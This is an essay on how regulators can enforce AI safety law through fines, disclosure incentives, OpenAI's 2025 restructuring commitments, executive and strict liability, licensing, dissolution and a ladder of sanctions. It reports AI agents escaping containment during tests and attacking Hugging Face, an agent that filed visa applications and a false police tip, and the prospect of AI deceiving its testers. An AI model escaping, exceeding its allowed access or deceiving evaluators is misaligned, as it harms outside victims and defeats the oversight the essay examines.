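The standard account of fines, in which angry shareholders discipline the board, also requires shareholders to have some power over managers. It fits two of the largest frontier developers poorly. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes with about an eighth of the shares, so the other owners pay most of any fine but can't replace him. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complains that this shields management from shareholder pressure. A fine may still influence these companies because executives own shares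 or dislike bad publicity, as the head of DuPont apparently did.

### Hiding, leaving and complying on paper

OpenAI's safety frameworks are the best evidence of compliance only on paper. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a LessWrong essay, warns that requiring companies to publish and follow a framework may lead them to write "toothless frameworks" that bind them to nothing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers OpenAI's 2025 restructuring a loss for the public, argues that something like this has already happened. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework covers models used only internally and commits the company to working with outside testers. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, largely covers models released to outsiders and says OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

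OpenAI therefore promises less in the legally binding document than in its older, voluntary framework. But it has not withdrawn that framework, and it paused some training when Astra approached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. So far, the threat of a penalty seems to have limited OpenAI's legal commitments more than its conduct.

Companies are unlikely to leave large markets to avoid fines. Suppose a developer makes a 50% profit on its sales in a country and expects a 10% chance each year of a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. The expected fine is 0.3% of turnover, so leaving pays only if the country provides less than 0.6% of the company's sales. A small country acting alone therefore has more reason than the EU to worry that companies will leave.

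Concealment is a more serious problem, because a developer often knows about an incident that nobody else does. If it stays silent, there is a probability *p* that the regulator finds out. The company then pays a fine *F*, and the victims, who now know what happened, collect damages *D*. If it reports the incident, it pays a reduced fine *R*, but the damages become certain. Reporting is cheaper when

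*R* + *D* < *p*(*F* + *D*)

which is the same as

*R* < *pF* − (1 − *p*)*D*

With a 10% chance of discovery, a $2 billion fine and $50 million in damages, the company will report if the reduced fine is below $155 million. Under SB 53's $1 million maximum fine, that threshold falls to about minus $45 million, so even cancelling the fine would not persuade the company to report.

A discount can therefore keep disclosure worthwhile for a company only if the full fine is large compared with the private claims. At the same 10% chance of discovery, a complete waiver is enough under SB 53 when the damages are below about $111,000, and under the AI Act's current maximum for OpenAI when they are below about $44 million. A higher fine gives the regulator more to offer in return for disclosure, although higher fines are usually blamed for making companies secretive.

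Confidential reports would also help, because *D* falls if the victims don't learn of the incident. SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of public records. Unfortunately, the secrecy that protects the company also leaves victims unaware that they may need to change their passwords.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered a discount of this kind for decades. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it. The agency can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the discount doesn't cover violations that caused serious harm.

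The condition about systematic checks would be useful for AI, because developers can't report incidents they haven't found. Kahn reports that Anthropic had only recently found its agent's visa applications and false police tip in old logs, which is apparently why it didn't tell the authorities until months after the events. A penalty discount for incidents found through such checks would give developers a reason to look for them.

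### Too weak for a catastrophe

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI make the opposite objection, that fines are far too weak. They argued about this in 2023 after Markus Anderljung and more than twenty other researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, which proposed safety standards backed by publicity and fines. The paper suggested keeping a company out of the market in very serious cases, such as when it ignored repeated instructions from a regulator. It also cautiously discussed licensing.

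In the LessWrong post *Frontier AI regulation*, a critic replied that fining companies and naming and shaming them were "totally inadequate". The critic thought that a developer that ignored a regulator might kill everyone, so the state had to prevent even a single breach, which required government oversight of training runs.

Justin Bullock, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed with the critic that the proposals were not ambitious, and said the aim had been to find measures that people from companies, universities and campaign groups could all support. But he knew of no way to guarantee perfect compliance, and he didn't think current models or those of the very near future required it. He thought regulators could set up an ordinary process first and tighten it before models became capable of killing everyone. He added that naming and shaming might affect leading AI companies more than people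 assumed. Anderljung, another co-author, agreed more with the critic. He thought the state would need to license the release of models and ideally the training of especially risky ones, with cloud providers checking that large customers had a licence. But he worried that nobody yet knew what a licence should require.

The critic is right that fines are not enough if one breach could be fatal. If fines halved the yearly chance of such a breach from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one breach in ten years would fall from 18% to just under 10%. That is a large benefit, but the remaining risk would still be unacceptable. Licensing doesn't remove the risk either, since a licensed company can break the conditions of its license and inspectors can miss the violation.

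Bullock's answer depended on regulators having time, and three years have since passed. The Hugging Face attack involved agents much more capable than any model of 2023, and SB 53's penalties remain trivial for the largest developers. The attack was recoverable, so it doesn't prove that fines came too late, but it makes starting with fines harder to defend while legislators delay the next step.

*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* defends modest measures on different grounds. Reporting rules and whistleblower protections could bring frightening incidents to light, and these might persuade governments to impose stronger rules. By the essay's own account, the evidence on whether small rules lead to bigger ones is mixed, and politicians may instead decide they have done enough.

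### Finer and heavier tools

| Tool | What it targets | What the regulator must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A past breach | That the company broke the rule | The company treats it as a cost of doing business |
| Conduct order with an outside monitor | A particular practice | Which practice is dangerous and how to check it | The order goes out of date, or the monitor misses what the company hides |
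| 2025 OpenAI agreement | The duties and powers of directors | Whether the directors are doing their job | The directors lack time, staff or information |
| Personal liability | Decisions by executives | Who knew what, and when | Executives avoid learning about problems |
| Strict liability | Harm to other people | Who caused the harm and how large it was | The victim doesn't sue, or the company can't pay |
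| Licensing | Models before release or training | Whether a model will be safe | The regulator misjudges the model or becomes too close to the company |
| Dissolution | The company itself | That it has repeatedly and seriously broken the law | Officials don't dare to use it, or a buyer carries on |

A conduct order can be much more precise than a fine, but only if it is worded precisely. California, which accuses OpenAI of being a "public nuisance", is seeking orders as well as money (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Four groups are suing five developers to stop them from building advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). A judge would have to decide which systems those are, and many of the same abilities help researchers develop vaccines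 or fix software. A badly worded order could block that research too, which would make it blunter than a fine.

An outside monitor can check whether a company is obeying an order. Florida's attorney general wants monitors, heavy fines and payments to victims for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). Slabe points out that an American court can also put a convicted company on probation and make it run a supervised compliance programme. At a frontier developer, it would be hard to find a monitor who understands the systems but hasn't worked for the company and doesn't hope to. The company also usually pays the monitor, so a court should choose the monitor and receive the reports directly.

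### The 2025 agreement with OpenAI

California and Delaware have tried a tool that targets a company's decision-makers. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may put a public goal ahead of profit. The two states' attorneys general allowed this only after obtaining 20 commitments. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), states do not often intervene in how a company is set up.

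The nonprofit foundation kept the sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors and the power to remove them, according to the state's announcement (Delaware News, 2025). On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can demand precautions or halt a model's release. The attorneys general oversee compliance with all 20 commitments (Not For Private Gain).

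The commitments don't tell OpenAI how to test a model, so the states needed little technical knowledge to write them. Some evidence suggests they work. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. At the earlier estimate of $104 million a month, delaying a major model by one day costs about $3.5 million, more than three times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

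But the committee didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test and said there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. It had monitors for the models' reasoning but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee.

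The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second such director and had not done so by September 2026. The committee's power to halt a release also comes too late if the danger arises during testing, unless the members hear about tests as they happen.

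This agreement would be hard to repeat elsewhere. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted their approval for its restructuring. Google and Meta are ordinary companies that need no such approval, so a legislature would have to impose similar duties on their directors.

### Liability for executives and for harm

Prosecutors could charge the person who made the decision, but a conviction usually requires a guilty mind. Slabe explains that American law holds a company criminally responsible for what its employees do on its behalf. An AI agent is not an employee and has no intentions that the law recognises, so no existing crime clearly fits the Hugging Face attack. He therefore proposes a new corporate offence for preventable harm by AI agents.

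Teachout thinks prosecutors give up too early. In an interview published by AI researcher Gary Marcus (Marcus, 2026, *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing*), she says the Justice Department should subpoena OpenAI's internal documents before accepting that nobody intended the break-ins. If staff knew that agents were getting out and carried on anyway, that could affect whether a crime occurred. She acknowledges that many experts who assume no documents show such knowledge expect civil liability but doubt that there was a crime.

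American law occasionally punishes executives without proof that they knew of the violation. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had got into one of its food warehouses and he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined only $250. Since 2016 Britain has required banks to name the senior manager responsible for each important area, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. A similar rule for AI would require companies to name one executive responsible for isolating test models. That person could not easily claim afterwards that the decision was someone else's.

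Personal liability can also give executives an incentive to avoid learning about problems. If knowing about a problem leads to prison, an executive may prefer not to receive the weekly list of escapes. The British approach reduces this incentive because ignorance can itself be a failure to take reasonable steps.

Criminal law also has a political advantage. Braman, Gabaldon and Cho argue in *Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability* (2025) that federal law leaves the states' criminal powers largely intact while overriding more of their regulations. If they are right, states could still prosecute AI companies after Congress overrode laws such as SB 53.

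Under strict liability, courts don't have to examine anyone's state of mind. Teachout bases her argument for it on an old rule from a dispute over a flooded mine. If a landowner brings something dangerous onto his land and it escapes, he pays for the damage however careful he was. American courts apply the rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether reasonable care could remove the danger, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value outweighs the risk. AI companies' own warnings would help a claimant on the first two points. Courts may hesitate on the others, since more than a billion people use AI and many find it valuable.

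A bigger weakness is that strict liability works only if a victim is willing to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also paid compensation. If the victims of AI accidents tend to be the developer's customers or partners, strict liability will deter less than its supporters expect, and the state has a reason to bring its own cases.

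Kahn also warns that strict liability could have side effects. It could discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download, because the developer would owe damages for uses it can't control and earns nothing from. It might also push developers to compete with their customers. A developer that is liable for a law firm's use of its model, for example, may decide to offer legal services itself so that it can supervise the work.

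Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but calls it "pointless" without the right regulation. He is arguing against people who use liability as a reason to have no other rules. Teachout worries that companies will accept a new regulator in exchange for protection from existing law, because new regulators are easier to control. Both authors want liability together with safety rules, and the meta-analysis of corporate crime also favoured combining measures.

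### Licensing and dissolution

Unlike tools that act after the harm, a licensing requirement would stop a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. But it demands the most from the regulator, who has to judge the model in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the government lacks technical expertise, and *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* adds that a sufficiently capable AI could deceive the people testing it. If the regulator's tests are poor, a licence may do harm by reassuring the public. Licensing makes most sense for the few activities where a mistake would be irreversible, such as training a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

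The most severe penalty is dissolution, in which a court ends a company's legal existence. Teachout considers it the strongest tool against companies that keep breaking the law, according to the subtitle of her interview with Marcus. Companies exist under state charters, and in Delaware, which chartered OpenAI and many other large companies, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. Public Citizen has asked California and Delaware to dissolve only OpenAI's nonprofit and give its assets to another body, which would leave the business running.

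If a court dissolved a frontier developer, its models would still exist, and a rival might buy them and hire its researchers within weeks. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general told the court that a buyer could reverse the company's restrictions on teenagers, because no law or order required them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They also worried about who would get users' private conversations. A court dissolving a frontier developer would need to attach safety conditions to the sale of its models to keep the danger from passing to the buyer.

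Dissolution is also the penalty a government is least likely to impose on a national champion. It has almost no value as a routine threat, but it could still matter as the last in a series of penalties if a company believed that years of defiance might eventually lead to it.

### A ladder of sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea of escalating sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew it as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate and comes back down when it cooperates. Most cases end at the bottom because companies can see the steps above. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic is weaker because companies know the regulator will rarely use it.

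Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed that companies write their own safety rules and the state enforce them. SB 53 does this, but it leaves out their requirement that the regulator approve the rules first. That approval is important because it would stop a company from promising almost nothing.

To see how the ladder could work, suppose an AI agent escapes during a test in March and copies login details from a university. The developer finds the escape in its logs in April but does not report it to anyone. In June a whistleblower tells the regulator.

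It isn't certain that the developer had to report this. Slabe cites a legal analysis which found that the new state AI laws arguably did not require a report even of the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission's guidelines do treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, but they are not binding (LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Assuming that the law is clear, the regulator could proceed as follows:

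1. It asks for a full report within 15 days and a search of old logs for similar escapes.
2. If the developer stalls, it publishes a warning that says what is missing.
3. It fines the developer for the missing report, but promises to waive fines for other escapes that the developer finds and reports itself.
4. It obtains an order stopping similar tests until an outside monitor has checked the isolation.
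5. If an executive has signed a false statement, prosecutors charge that person.
6. If the developer breaks the order, the regulator suspends its newest model.
7. If the developer still refuses, the state asks a court to dissolve it.

Suppose the search of old logs costs $3 million. A company that considers only money would not do it to avoid a $1 million fine, even a certain one. But a suspension like Anthropic's in June could cost about $162 million, so a 2% chance that stalling will eventually lead to one is enough to justify the search. The small fine can work if the developer sees it as a warning that a suspension could follow. At the Haifa day-care centres, the fine may have done the opposite and convinced parents that nothing worse would follow.

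No authority has the full range of enforcement tools, from mild to severe. The European Commission comes closest, because it can request information, impose a fine and withdraw a model, but it cannot prosecute executives. California can sue for penalties and court orders, but it does not license AI companies and so has no licence it could suspend. In 2026 the US government relied mainly on voluntary requests, the mildest tool, and export controls, one of the most severe. It had little to use against moderately serious misconduct.

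Courts can also make escalation to harsher measures too slow, as Meta's long dispute with the FTC shows. A legislature could help by setting short deadlines for the milder measures and letting orders take effect during an appeal.

Ayres and Braithwaite assume that the regulator will get another chance if persuasion fails, which is reasonable for a late report or a stolen password. If an experiment could cause irreversible harm, the regulator should start at the fourth step and stop the experiment until the developer has shown that it is safe.
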